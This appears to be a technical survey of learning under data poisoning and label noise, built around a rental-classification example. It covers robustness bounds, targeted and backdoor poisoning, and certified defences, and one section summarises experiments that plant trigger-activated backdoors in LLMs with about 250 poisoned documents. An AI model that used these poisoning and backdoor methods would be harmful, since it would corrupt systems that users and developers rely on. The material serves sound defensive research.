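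- If no input lies within $\gamma_0$ of the boundary, the error is of order OPT/$\gamma_0$, again up to a logarithm.

For OPT = 0.01, √OPT is 0.1, so if 1% of labels are wrong, the network could make errors on about 10% of flats. This estimate leaves out the constants, which make the bound much weaker. With standard Gaussian features and α = 0.1, the full bound is about 19 at OPT = 0.01, and it drops below 1 only when fewer than one label in about 80,000 is wrong.

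The bound applies to the noisy distribution. When the clean labels follow the best linear rule, the clean error is at most the noisy error plus OPT, so it satisfies a bound of the same order.

The proof extends an old argument for the perceptron. It compares the hidden weights with a reference network in which every neuron follows the best linear classifier. As long as the error is well above the bound, each step increases the correlation between the two by at least a fixed amount on average, so the correlation grows in proportion to T. The norm of the weights grows only like √T, and the correlation cannot exceed the norm, so the error must become small at some point. Because the slope α is positive, every neuron contributes to the correlation, whatever its current weights. The result of the calculation does not depend on the width.

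The theorem does not identify the good step, but the office could choose one with a validation set. Frei and colleagues did this in simulations with two Gaussian clusters. They flipped every label within a chosen distance of the boundary and 10% of the remaining labels at random. With 1,000 neurons, the network's error was almost exactly OPT for values of OPT up to 0.30, far below √OPT.

At OPT = 0.25, the network still learned an almost straight boundary. The best possible classifier for the noisy labels would have an error of about 8% on them, because it would also reproduce the adversary's flips near the boundary. It would be wrong on about 16% of the clean labels, whereas a straight boundary is right on all of them. A network with three hidden layers came close to the best possible accuracy on the noisy labels, but its clean risk was higher than the shallower network's.

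### Why early stopping helps

Frei and colleagues' network could not easily reproduce the adversary's rule. A more flexible network may eventually do so, but it usually learns the clean pattern first, an assumption behind Shen and Sanghavi's trimming method. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove a version of this assumption for one-hidden-layer networks with smooth activations and squared loss.

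One guarantee applies when the inputs form K tight clusters of similar size, with one correct label per cluster. Labels lie between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes differ by at least Δ. In each cluster, at most a fraction Δ/8 of the labels may be wrong. If the network is wide enough and training stops after a suitable number of steps, the network predicts the correct class for every input in every cluster, including the training examples with wrong labels.

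With two classes labelled −1 and +1, Δ = 2 and up to 25% of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. The limit takes this form because squared loss pulls predictions towards the cluster's average label. Wrong labels move that average by at most 2ε, or Δ/4, so it stays closest to the correct class. With ten evenly spaced classes, the limit falls to 2.8%. The adversary may choose which labels to change within a cluster, but the limit on each cluster rules out the earlier attack that corrupts half of the studios.

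The proof uses the Jacobian J, a matrix with one row per training example and one column per weight. Each entry is the derivative of that example's prediction with respect to that weight. If r is the vector of residuals and h the step size, a gradient step gives approximately

$$r_{i+1}\approx(I-hJJ^\top)\,r_i .$$

At each step, the part of the residual associated with a singular value s of J shrinks by a factor of 1 − hs². Flats in the same cluster have almost identical rows in J, so a change in weights that raises the prediction for one raises the predictions for all of them. These shared changes have large singular values, while giving two similar flats different predictions requires a change with a small singular value.

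Four similar flats have recorded labels +1, +1, +1 and −1, but the last should be +1. Their average label is 0.5, and the wrong label lies 1.5 below it. If all predictions start at zero, and hs² is 0.5 for the shared movement and 0.001 for movements within the cluster, all four predictions are close to 0.5 after ten steps. The prediction for the mislabelled flat remains positive, and so correct, for about 400 steps. After 5,000 steps it is −0.99, and the network has fitted the wrong label.

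Fitting wrong labels also requires larger changes to the weights. Li and colleagues show that if two inputs lie within a distance r of each other and have labels Δ apart, the weights must typically move a distance of at least order Δ/r to fit both. This supports penalizing distance from the initial weights as an alternative to early stopping.

Real images have some of the assumed structure. The Jacobian of a network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of aeroplanes and cars had only 10 to 20 singular values greater than a tenth of the largest. In an MNIST experiment, Li and colleagues replaced half of the training labels with random ones. A network stopped early still gave the correct label to almost all training images. With much longer training, the network fitted the random labels and its test accuracy fell.

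The theorem still requires clusters much tighter than those in most data, and it covers only inputs close to a cluster centre. The right stopping time also depends on the cluster geometry, which the office would not know.

### Recovering the weights from poisoned responses

An iterative method can approximately recover the true weights of one restricted type of regression network. *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack* (Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar, 2020) studies networks that average k leaky ReLU neurons. The neurons share one weight vector w but apply it to different fixed transformations of the input, as in a simple convolutional network.

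Clean responses come exactly from such a network with weights w\*. The adversary attacks each example with probability β and adds any value between −θ and θ to its response. The algorithm, Neuro-Tron, resembles SGD but omits the derivative of the activation. For a single ReLU neuron, the simplest version updates the weights by

$$w\leftarrow w+h\,(y-f_w(x))\,x .$$

If the inputs are symmetric around zero, have a finite fourth moment and meet a condition on the network's transformations, the method satisfies, with probability at least 1 − t,

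$$\|w-w^*\|\le\frac{\theta}{\sqrt{c\,t}}$$

after a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the required precision. The constant c falls as β rises and must be positive.

The constant c depends on the scale of the features, which the office can change before training. Without rescaling, a single ReLU neuron with ten standard Gaussian features has c = 1/(3.08β) − 1, and the theorem fails once the adversary attacks more than 32% of examples. With the best scale, the root-mean-square prediction error is at most about 6.2βθ/√t. At 95% confidence, this bound is 276 euros if the adversary attacks 1% of responses by up to 1,000 euros each, and about 28,000 euros if it attacks every response by up to that amount.

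Part of this error is unavoidable. By attacking every example, the adversary can replace each response with the prediction of other weights $w_{\rm adv}$, provided these predictions never differ from the true ones by more than θ. Any algorithm that recovers the weights from clean data will then recover $w_{\rm adv}$. If inputs have length at most R, the adversary can choose $w_{\rm adv}$ at a distance θ/R from w\*. Karmakar and colleagues therefore call their result nearly optimal in the sense that the upper and lower bounds both grow in proportion to θ. The factor 1/√t appears only in the upper bound.

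### When fitting wrong labels is harmless

Early stopping prevents a network from fitting wrong labels. It is unnecessary in some settings, because a model can fit every wrong label and still predict clean labels well. Researchers call this benign overfitting.

For example, suppose each input is yμ plus standard Gaussian noise in d = 100,000 dimensions, where y is the clean label and μ is a fixed signal. There are n = 100 training examples, 20 of which have flipped labels. Let the weight vector of a linear classifier be the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its recorded label.

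Each training input contributes its squared length, about 100,000, to its own score. With ‖μ‖² = 200, the signal in the other inputs shifts the score of a mislabelled example by only about 12,000 in the opposite direction, so the classifier fits all 20 wrong labels. For a new input, the signal contributes (80 − 20) × 200 = 12,000 in the correct direction, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 3,300, so the clean error rate is about 0.01%.

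The classifier memorises each wrong label through noise unique to that example, and a new input shares almost none of that noise. Low error on new inputs still requires a strong enough signal. With ‖μ‖² = 10, the classifier again fits every training label, but the signal contributes only 600 to a new input's score, and the clean error rate is about 42%.

*Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik, 2025) proves that benign overfitting occurs for maximum-margin linear classifiers under much broader conditions than earlier work required, including with noisy labels. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) extends the analysis to classifiers with an intercept and shows that gradient descent converges in direction to the classifier in its error bound. For noisy labels, one of its conditions is that the total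 variance of the feature noise exceeds order $n^{3/2}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. If the noise in every feature has variance 1, then 10,000 examples would need more than a million features, ignoring constants.

*Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) shows that when a transformer is trained on partly flipped labels, overfitting is benign if N·SNR² is at least some constant and harmful if it is at most another constant, where N is the sample size and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. With SNR = 0.1, the change occurs at around 100 examples, ignoring constants. The theorem also limits the flip rate and makes assumptions about the dimension, the initial weights and the learning rate.

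Almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks require many more dimensions than examples, as *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out. The rental data, with ten features and 10,000 flats, are far from that setting. A new flat has close neighbours in the training data, so a memorised error can affect its prediction. For example, if similar flats have the same clean label and 20% of recorded labels are wrong, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training flat gives the wrong label to about 20% of new flats, however large the sample becomes.

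A network could limit this harm by fitting each wrong label with a very narrow spike, as in Fan and colleagues' construction, but gradient descent is not guaranteed to find such a network. It evidently did not in Li and colleagues' MNIST experiment, which used 50,000 training images of 784 pixels each.

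## Poisoning aimed at particular inputs

A low average error allows large errors on rare inputs, and some attackers care only about those inputs. If a network misclassifies every flat in a group that makes up 0.0001 of the market, the group adds at most 0.0001 to the clean error rate. A clean test set of 10,000 flats contains one such flat on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

### When the adversary knows the test flat

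Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an adversary who wants one specific prediction to be wrong. The housing office has a sample S of n labelled flats and must classify one more flat x, with true label y, from the same market. The adversary sees both the sample and the new flat, then replaces up to a fraction ε of the records. The targeted risk is

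$$P_{S,(x,y)}\big(\text{some } S' \text{ within } \varepsilon n \text{ replacements of } S \text{ gives } \hat f_{S'}(x)\ne y\big),$$

where $\hat f_{S'}$ is the classifier trained on S′. Under strong contamination, the adversary picks one altered sample, which then has to serve for all new flats. Here each new flat gets its own altered sample, so the adversary can spend the whole budget on it.

Suppose 20 rare types of flat each make up 0.5% of the market, and one common type makes up the other 90%. Each type has a single correct label, which cannot be inferred from the labels of other types. The office's 10,000 records include about 50 flats of each rare type. With ε = 1%, the adversary can replace 100 records, enough to relabel every record of the new flat's type if that type is rare. Those records could then have either label, whatever the correct one is. Any method is therefore wrong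 on at least half of the rare flats for some assignment of correct labels, so the targeted risk is at least 5%. Against an adversary who does not know the new flat, enough data can bring the error close to 2ε, or 2%, whatever the number of types.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that if the class contains a perfect classifier, the best possible targeted risk is of order εV, where V is the VC dimension. Their lower bound uses the same construction, with V − 1 rare types that each have probability ε/2. It shows that in some market the targeted risk must be at least εV/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller, even for randomised methods.

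### Partition and vote

The upper bound comes from a method that splits the data into about 7εn groups, trains a classifier on each group and takes a majority vote. With 10,000 flats and ε = 0.1%, the adversary can replace 10 records, and the method makes 70 groups of about 143 flats. Each replaced record affects only one group, so the adversary can change at most 10 votes. The majority vote can be wrong on a flat only if at least 25 of the 70 classifiers misclassified it before the attack. By Markov's inequality, the share of flats with that many wrong votes is at most 70/25 = 2.8 times the average error of one classifier.

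Hanneke and colleagues use a looser count, which gives

$$\text{targeted risk}\le6\times\text{clean error after training on }\tfrac{1}{7\varepsilon}\text{ flats}.$$

If the class contains a perfect classifier, an algorithm that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 has expected error at most V/(m+1) after training on m examples. With m = 1/(7ε), this bound is below 7εV, so the targeted risk is at most 42εV. Making four groups per replaced record instead of seven, and counting votes exactly, would reduce the constant from 42 to about 16.

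The group size depends on ε but not on n. An adversary who controls 0.1% of the data therefore limits this guarantee to what can be learned from 143 clean flats, even if the office has a billion records.

A linear classifier on ten features has V = 11, so the bound is 4.6% if one record in 10,000 is replaced and 46% if ten are. The bound is vacuous for large networks. A network that can fit every possible labelling of its n training flats has a VC dimension of at least n. Replacing one record gives ε = 1/n, so 42εV is at least 42, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. This already applies to the office's network, which has about 1,000 hidden neurons.

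The lower bound describes the worst market for the class, so it does not imply that one record ruins every such network. When V is as large as n, even clean data may give little information about that market. The inequality with the factor of 6 is more useful in practice because it does not contain V. If networks trained on 143 flats are wrong about 2% of new flats on average, the targeted risk of their vote is at most 12%. The margin of the vote also gives a guarantee for each prediction, and partition-based certificates rely on this guarantee.

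### When no classifier is perfect

Let OPT be the lowest clean error rate in the class. When OPT is above zero, partition and vote has a targeted risk of at most C·OPT plus a term of order εV, for some constant C greater than 1. Hanneke and colleagues show that no deterministic method can achieve a C below 2.

Suppose the office has 10,000 records of identical flats, each with a 50% chance of being above the rent threshold, and predicts the majority label. Any prediction is wrong half the time, so OPT is 50%. The number of records above the threshold has a standard deviation of 50, so an adversary who can replace 100 records can nearly always reverse the majority. An adversary who also knows the next flat's label can make the office wrong about 98% of the time.

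Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) found in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that randomness removes this problem. Suppose the office draws 101 of the records at random after the attack and predicts their majority label. The 100 replacements lower the share of correct labels from about 50% to 49%, so the prediction is wrong about 58% of the time. The excess error is 8 percentage points, close to √ε, which is 10%. A smaller draw would resist the attack better but make more mistakes in a market split 55 to 45.

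The learner picks classifier h from a class of m classifiers with probability proportional to $e^{-t\hat R(h)}$, where $\hat R(h)$ is the training error rate of h and $t=\sqrt{\ln m/\varepsilon}$. Replacing a fraction ε of the records changes each training error by at most ε, so it changes each probability by a factor of at most $e^{2t\varepsilon}=e^{2\sqrt{\varepsilon\ln m}}$, which is close to 1 when ε ln m is small. In exchange for this stability, the average training error can be up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon\ln m}$ above the minimum.

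An infinite class first has to be reduced to a finite set of representative classifiers. For ε below 1/(4V) and large enough n, the smallest excess error over OPT that any method can guarantee then satisfies

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon V}}{36}\le\text{excess error}\le36\sqrt{\varepsilon V}\,\ln\frac{e}{\varepsilon V}.$$

The upper bound holds even if the adversary sees the method's random choices in advance. But for the linear classifier with V = 11, the bound is below 1 only when the adversary controls fewer than one record in 2.5 million. For a network that can fit any labels, the bound does not cover even one replaced record, and the finite set would be far too large to search. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that more data does not remove the excess, because for every method there is a fixed distribution on which the excess stays at order √(εV) for infinitely many sample sizes.

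### Room for a backdoor

Targeted risk still averages over clean flats, so it does not cover inputs with a trigger that never occurs in the clean market. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask when a class of classifiers allows a backdoor. They assume the class contains a perfect classifier h\*. The trigger alters an input without changing its true label, and the attacker adds mislabelled triggered examples to the training data.

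Their answer depends on the memorisation capacity of the class. This is the largest number k of disjoint sets of inputs that the class can label in all $2^k$ ways while agreeing with h\* on clean inputs with probability one. The capacity is at most V.

Suppose the rental records include an eleventh feature, a flag for houseboats, which is zero for every flat on the market. A linear classifier can give this flag any weight without changing its predictions on clean inputs, so the capacity is at least 1. In general, if inputs with d features lie in an s-dimensional subspace, linear classifiers have capacity at least d − s. The capacity is zero if the possible inputs fill a convex region and every part of it has positive probability, because two linear rules that disagree anywhere inside the region also disagree on some clean inputs.

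Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor is possible in their framework exactly when the class has a capacity of at least 1 for the sets of inputs that the permitted triggers can produce. The proof treats the backdoor as a second learning task. A classifier with no training errors fits all the triggered examples, and ordinary VC theory then implies that it gives the attacker's label to most new triggered inputs. For a failure rate a on triggered inputs and failure probability δ, the attacker needs on the order of

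$$\frac{V+\ln(1/\delta)}{a}$$

examples. The number of clean examples does not appear. With V = 12 for the eleven features and a = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 300, ignoring constants, whether the office has 10,000 clean records or ten million.

Zero capacity rules out only backdoors that leave clean predictions unchanged with probability one. A ReLU network can fit a planted example with a narrow spike, as in Fan and colleagues' construction. The spike usually covers a tiny share of clean inputs, so it does not count toward capacity, but this difference would hardly matter to an attacker.

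A bound in terms of ε can still cover backdoors if the loss counts a flat as an error whenever some permitted trigger would make the classifier misclassify it. This loss lies between 0 and 1, so the earlier conversion from corrupted to clean risk applies. If h\* withstands every permitted trigger and the office minimises this loss with unlimited data, triggers can cause errors on at most a fraction ε/(1−ε) of clean flats.

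Manoj and Blum prove a related finite-sample result, in which the learner either finds a classifier that resists backdoors or detects that the data are corrupt. The learner must know the set of possible triggers, and minimising the loss under those triggers can be computationally intractable. Manoj and Blum also show that, when the corrupted share of the data is small enough, learning a backdoor-resistant classifier is statistically equivalent to filtering out enough of the poisoned examples.

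### One planted record

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for regularised linear classifiers, one planted record in a random direction can, with high probability, make the trained model give the attacker's label to every triggered input. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the training method, the number of records n, a bound R on the length of genuine inputs and the range of the model's outputs, but no individual records.

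As in the earlier example of benign overfitting, the planted record raises its own score in proportion to its squared length. Genuine inputs can offset this increase only to the extent that they point in a similar direction. If the cosine of the angle between the planted record and any genuine input is at most τ, the guarantee requires the planted record to be longer than nτR.

With ten features and 10,000 flats, some genuine inputs will point in a fairly similar direction to the planted record, so it would typically have to be thousands of times longer than any genuine one. A simple range check would catch it. Even with a million features and inputs in random directions, the factor is about 50. Peinemann and colleagues report that much shorter records achieved 100% success on seven real datasets with no observable loss of clean accuracy, but they do not study whether defences would detect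 the planted record.

The condition is much weaker if the genuine data do not use the chosen direction, as with the houseboat flag. Then τ is zero and the required length no longer depends on n. The regularised loss also splits into two separate problems: the genuine records determine the weights on the ten real features, and the planted record determines the weight on the flag. The clean and poisoned linear models therefore make identical predictions on every clean flat, so no clean test set can reveal the backdoor.

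For other distributions, Peinemann and colleagues bound the clean risk, which they define as the expected discrepancy from the best predictor for clean data:

$$\text{clean risk}\le\frac{1}{1-1/n}\times\text{risk on the poisoned distribution}.$$

With 10,000 records the factor is 1.0001, and they conclude that the attack has limited impact on clean predictions. But the bound does not compare the poisoned model with one trained on clean data, and its right side can be large. One example is linear regression with a single feature, uniform between −1 and 1, and a response equal to that feature. A planted record long enough for their regression theorem is more than 20,000 times longer than any genuine input. Minimizing squared loss then moves the fitted slope from 1 to almost 0, so the model predicts roughly zero for every clean input. The bound still holds because the risk on the poisoned distribution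 has risen too. With many features, the damage is smaller because the planted record constrains only one direction.

The theorem for ReLU networks covers very wide networks of any depth, without biases, trained with squared loss by gradient flow, the continuous-time version of gradient descent. The proof assumes, without proving it, that the weights stay close to their random starting values and that the residuals remain bounded. Under these conditions, a random direction stays distinguishable from the genuine inputs through every layer, and the network eventually fits the planted record. Doubling the input of a network without biases doubles its output, so a strong enough trigger can outweigh the rest of the input. Networks with biases lack this property. The result that clean predictions stay identical applies only to linear models.

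### A near-constant number of documents

The largest experiments on this question involve language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, and also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

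The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers assumed that attackers control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be about 155,000 documents for the largest model.

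Because only three document counts were tested, the threshold could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest and largest models without changing which attacks succeeded. However, the models acquired the backdoor at similar stages of training and after similar numbers of poisoned documents, which supports the description "near-constant".

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a trigger that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack required more poisoned examples when many were packed into each batch, perhaps because it takes a certain number of separate gradient steps on poisoned data. In fine-tuning experiments, where the trigger made models comply with harmful requests, increasing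 the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on success.

If a fixed number k of the n training examples are poisoned, the poisoned fraction ε = k/n shrinks as the dataset grows. Every bound with a floor of order ε or √ε then improves, even though the backdoor keeps working. This can happen because those bounds limit average loss on clean data, and the poisoned models still wrote ordinary text without the trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that clean perplexity does depend on the poisoned fraction, worsening roughly as a power of it.

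The targeted rate εV equals kV/n. Developers who follow the standard ratio increase the training data in proportion to the number of parameters. If V grows at least as fast as the number of parameters, V/n does not fall, and the rate is no reason to expect larger models to be safer. This is only an analogy, since Hanneke and colleagues' theorem covers classification of clean inputs. Manoj and Blum's formula fits the experiments only in part. It correctly does not depend on the amount of clean data, but it grows with V, and Souly and colleagues saw no such growth across model sizes. The formula gives a number of poisoned examples that is sufficient for any backdoor in Manoj and Blum's framework, and a simple trigger may need far fewer.

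Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic safety training. In their language-switching experiments, training on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps slowly weakened the backdoor, and the rate depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into earlier batches. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in particular situations, would require more poisoned data.

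## Certificates for a particular dataset and training procedure

Researchers can state a risk bound before collecting data, and it holds for most random samples from a distribution. They compute a poisoning certificate afterward for a particular dataset and training procedure, including details such as the random seed and the stopping time. A typical certificate for a housing office's 10,000 records guarantees that changing nine or fewer of them in any way would not change the prediction for one particular flat. The guarantee does not require independent examples or moment conditions.

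The office can use a certificate even if its data are already poisoned. If the attacker altered at most nine records, the certificate covers the original dataset, so training on the clean data would have led to the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is both correct and certified against attacks up to a given size.

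### Partition and vote

The partition-and-vote method behind Hanneke and colleagues' rates for targeted poisoning also yields certificates. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash function to assign each training example to one of k parts and trains a separate network on each part. The hash depends only on the example, so adding or deleting an example changes at most one vote.

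Suppose 100 networks vote 70 to 30 that a flat is above the rent threshold. A tie requires 20 changed votes, so 19 insertions or deletions cannot change the prediction. An altered record counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because its new hash may put it in a different part. The prediction is therefore guaranteed against only nine altered records. If the office assigns parts by a registration number that the attacker cannot change, an altered record stays in its part, and the prediction is guaranteed against 19.

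Levine and Feizi also have a version for label flips that assigns images to parts without using their labels. Each network can then learn from all the images, but only from the labels in its own part. The table gives the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. Attack size is the number of insertions and deletions for general corruption, and the number of flipped labels for label-flip attacks.

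| Dataset and corruption | Parts | Attack size | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, general | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST, general | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, general | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10, general | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

With k votes, a certificate can cover at most k/2 changes. Splitting the data into more parts raises this limit but leaves less data for each network. With 3,000 parts, each network trains on about 20 digits and is right only half the time, but the vote is right 93.4% of the time. Photographs are harder to learn from small samples. With 50 parts of about 1,000 photographs each, the typical certificate covers nine insertions or deletions in a training set of 50,000, and clean accuracy is only 70.2%. The labels-only version reaches 90.9% clean accuracy with the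 same number of parts because it learns features once from all the photographs.

Training 3,000 small networks to classify digits takes about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, though they can be trained in parallel. Large models take far more computation to train. A developer would need at least 500 of them, trained separately, to certify a prediction against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, even if all the models agreed.

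*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example to train several networks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes m clean examples, no method can tolerate more than about n/m poisoned examples in a training set of n. If this is true, partition and vote is optimal up to a constant factor, provided the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

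The certificate also applies to inputs with a backdoor trigger, since poisoning can change no more votes on them than on clean inputs. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not already cause a model trained on clean data to misclassify the input.

### Smoothing over random label flips

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, protect against wrong labels by adding random ones. Imagine that the office flips each training label with probability q, retrains, classifies one flat, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that comes up most often. If that class has probability p, an adversary who flips r labels beforehand cannot change the prediction as long as

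$$r\le\frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{q}{1-q}} .$$

The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart. If an adversary flips r labels and every label is then flipped at random with probability q, the divergence between the original and altered label sets is r(1−2q) ln((1−q)/q). Lowering the predicted class's probability from p to one half requires a divergence of at least −½ ln(4p(1−p)). With q = 0.4 and p = 0.99, the prediction is therefore certified against up to 19 adversarial flips.

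With less random noise, the same p certifies fewer flips. At q = 0.1, p = 0.99 certifies none, and certifying 19 flips would require 1 − p to be about $2\times10^{-30}$. No feasible number of retrainings could confirm such a small probability.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid retraining by using a least-squares classifier on fixed features. Its output is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a standard tail bound limits the probability that random flips change the predicted class. The resulting certificate is deterministic, and the extra computation per prediction grows only linearly with the number of training examples. However, the certificate covers only label flips, and the features must not depend on the attacker's labels.

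On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy stayed at 50% up to 175 flips, less than half as many as for the labels-only version of partition and vote. On 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, attacks tailored to each test photograph could make an undefended model misclassify more than 99% of the test photographs with at most 23 flips each. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% against the same number of flips. In a task that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, smoothing reduced clean accuracy moderately, from 99.1% for an undefended network to 94.5%.

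### Bounds on every reachable weight

Voting and smoothing both replace the original model with a different one. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies a single network trained by ordinary gradient steps. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight. At every step, it bounds the gradients that any permitted corruption could produce and adjusts the limits to match. The final limits enclose every network that the attacker could have produced. If all of these networks put an input in the same class, no permitted corruption could have changed that prediction.

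The permitted corruption can either change some examples by a limited amount or add, remove or replace whole examples. Planted examples can have arbitrarily large gradients, so the method must limit gradients, for example by clipping them. Apart from this limit, the method does not change training or clean accuracy.

The limits can become much too wide. Suppose the office fits one constant w to the rents of ten flats, all equal to 10, with loss r²/2 and step size 0.1, and an attacker may change one rent to anything between 0 and 20. The average rent then lies between 9 and 11, and after 50 steps the possible values of w span 1.99. Simple interval arithmetic gives a span of 233 because it combines the largest possible w with the gradient for the smallest, although the two cannot occur together, and this error compounds at every step.

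In this example, altering a second rent doubles the computed span, and using a batch of 100 flats instead of ten cuts it to a tenth. In a network, each layer also multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain activations, so the limits tend to widen with size and depth. The certificates remain sound, meaning that no prediction is certified if a permitted attack could change it. But they are incomplete, so some safe predictions may not be certified. Sosnin and colleagues also use mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation with some whole-number variables, to tighten the limits, though this takes more computation.

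### Exact worst cases

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) expresses the whole training run as one optimisation problem. Binary variables mark the altered examples and the active ReLU neurons, and constraints reproduce each gradient step and the final predictions. The solver searches for the most damaging corruption, and every solution it finds is a working attack. It also proves upper limits on the damage, each of which is a valid certificate. When the damage from the worst attack found equals the upper limit, the certificate is exact for that random seed and data order.

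So far the exact method works only for very small problems. The experiments used single linear layers, 80 to 320 training examples and a time limit of one hour. With 100 examples, the solver proved the worst case only for five or fewer label flips. There are about 75 million ways to flip five of 100 labels and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. The method was still useful here, because earlier incomplete methods certified 0% accuracy on all the problems. The paper attributes the 0% results to the small datasets, which fits the effect of batch size in the rental example.

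Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks against Label Poisoning*, study infinitely wide networks, which avoids tracking gradient steps. With a suitable loss, such a network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classifier that maximises the margin between classes. The support vector machine's optimality conditions can be written as linear constraints with three binary variables for each labelled example, so a solver can find the worst label flips exactly.

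They applied this to graph networks, which can classify linked items such as papers that cite one another. One dataset had two classes and 20 labelled papers. By flipping four labels chosen separately for each test paper, an attacker could change any prediction. If the attacker had to flip the same four labels for the whole test set, more than 40% of predictions stayed the same in the graph networks compared. With 20 labels, there are only 6,196 ways to flip at most four, so one could also solve the support vector machine for each.

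With high probability, the output of a network of finite width W differs from that of the support vector machine by an amount of order ln W/√W. Ignoring constants, this is 0.22 at W = 1,000, where the loss pushes outputs towards +1 or −1. Predictions near zero therefore lose their certificate. Computing the certificates can take time exponential in the number of labelled examples, so the largest graphs that can be certified are citation networks with few labels.

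### Limiting the influence of each example

Some training procedures limit the influence of every example by design, so they protect without a separate calculation for each dataset. Differentially private training is the best-known example. A randomised procedure is differentially private with parameters α and δ if changing one record raises the probability of any outcome from P to at most $e^{\alpha}P+\delta$. (The usual symbol for α is ε, which here stands for the contamination fraction.) Private training typically clips each example's gradient and adds random noise.

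If δ is zero, applying the definition k times gives a guarantee against k altered records:

$$P(\text{error after poisoning})\le e^{k\alpha}\,P(\text{error on clean data}).$$

The error can be a mistake on a single input, including one with a trigger. The probability is over the noise in training, which the attacker must not know. With α = 0.1, ten altered records can raise an error probability of 5% to at most 13.6%. To keep the error probability from more than doubling when 1% of the office's 10,000 records are bad, α must be below 0.007. Practical values of α are often much larger. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments on private training with α = 8, where the bound on the increase from one altered record is already a factor of about 3,000.

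One can also add the noise to predictions instead of training. The amount normally depends on how much one record could change a prediction in the worst possible dataset, which is often far more than it could in the actual dataset. Sosnin and colleagues use the weight limits from *Abstract Gradient Training* to show that particular predictions are stable, so less noise is enough.

Labiad and colleagues' method, BBoxER, limits the information that reaches a language model after pre-training. An optimiser makes a small change to the weights, compares the new model with an earlier one on the whole training set, and receives only the result of which did better. If each comparison has two outcomes, b comparisons can lead to at most $2^b$ final models, and the initial model and the random seed determine which models are possible.

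If an attacker changes the preferences of m out of s examples in each comparison, their theorem limits the probability of ending up with a different model to

$$b\,\frac{2m+1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}} .$$

In the main setting, with 150 comparisons and 7,473 mathematics problems, the bound is 2.1 even if only one preference is changed, so it gives no guarantee. The proof also understates the probability of a near-tie by a factor of two, and correcting this raises the bound to 4.2. The proof assumes that preferences are independent, which is doubtful when later models depend on earlier comparisons over the same problems.

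The short list of possible models supports a more useful guarantee, which the paper does not derive. With 95% confidence, every model on the list has an expected accuracy on new clean problems within 8.5 percentage points of its accuracy on the clean training sample. Replacing 1% of the training problems changes the measured accuracy by at most one percentage point. So whichever model on the list the attacker causes training to produce, its expected accuracy on clean problems is at most 9.5 points below its accuracy on the poisoned sample. This guarantee requires the clean training problems to be independent draws that were not used in pre-training. It covers only average accuracy, so it does not rule out backdoors.

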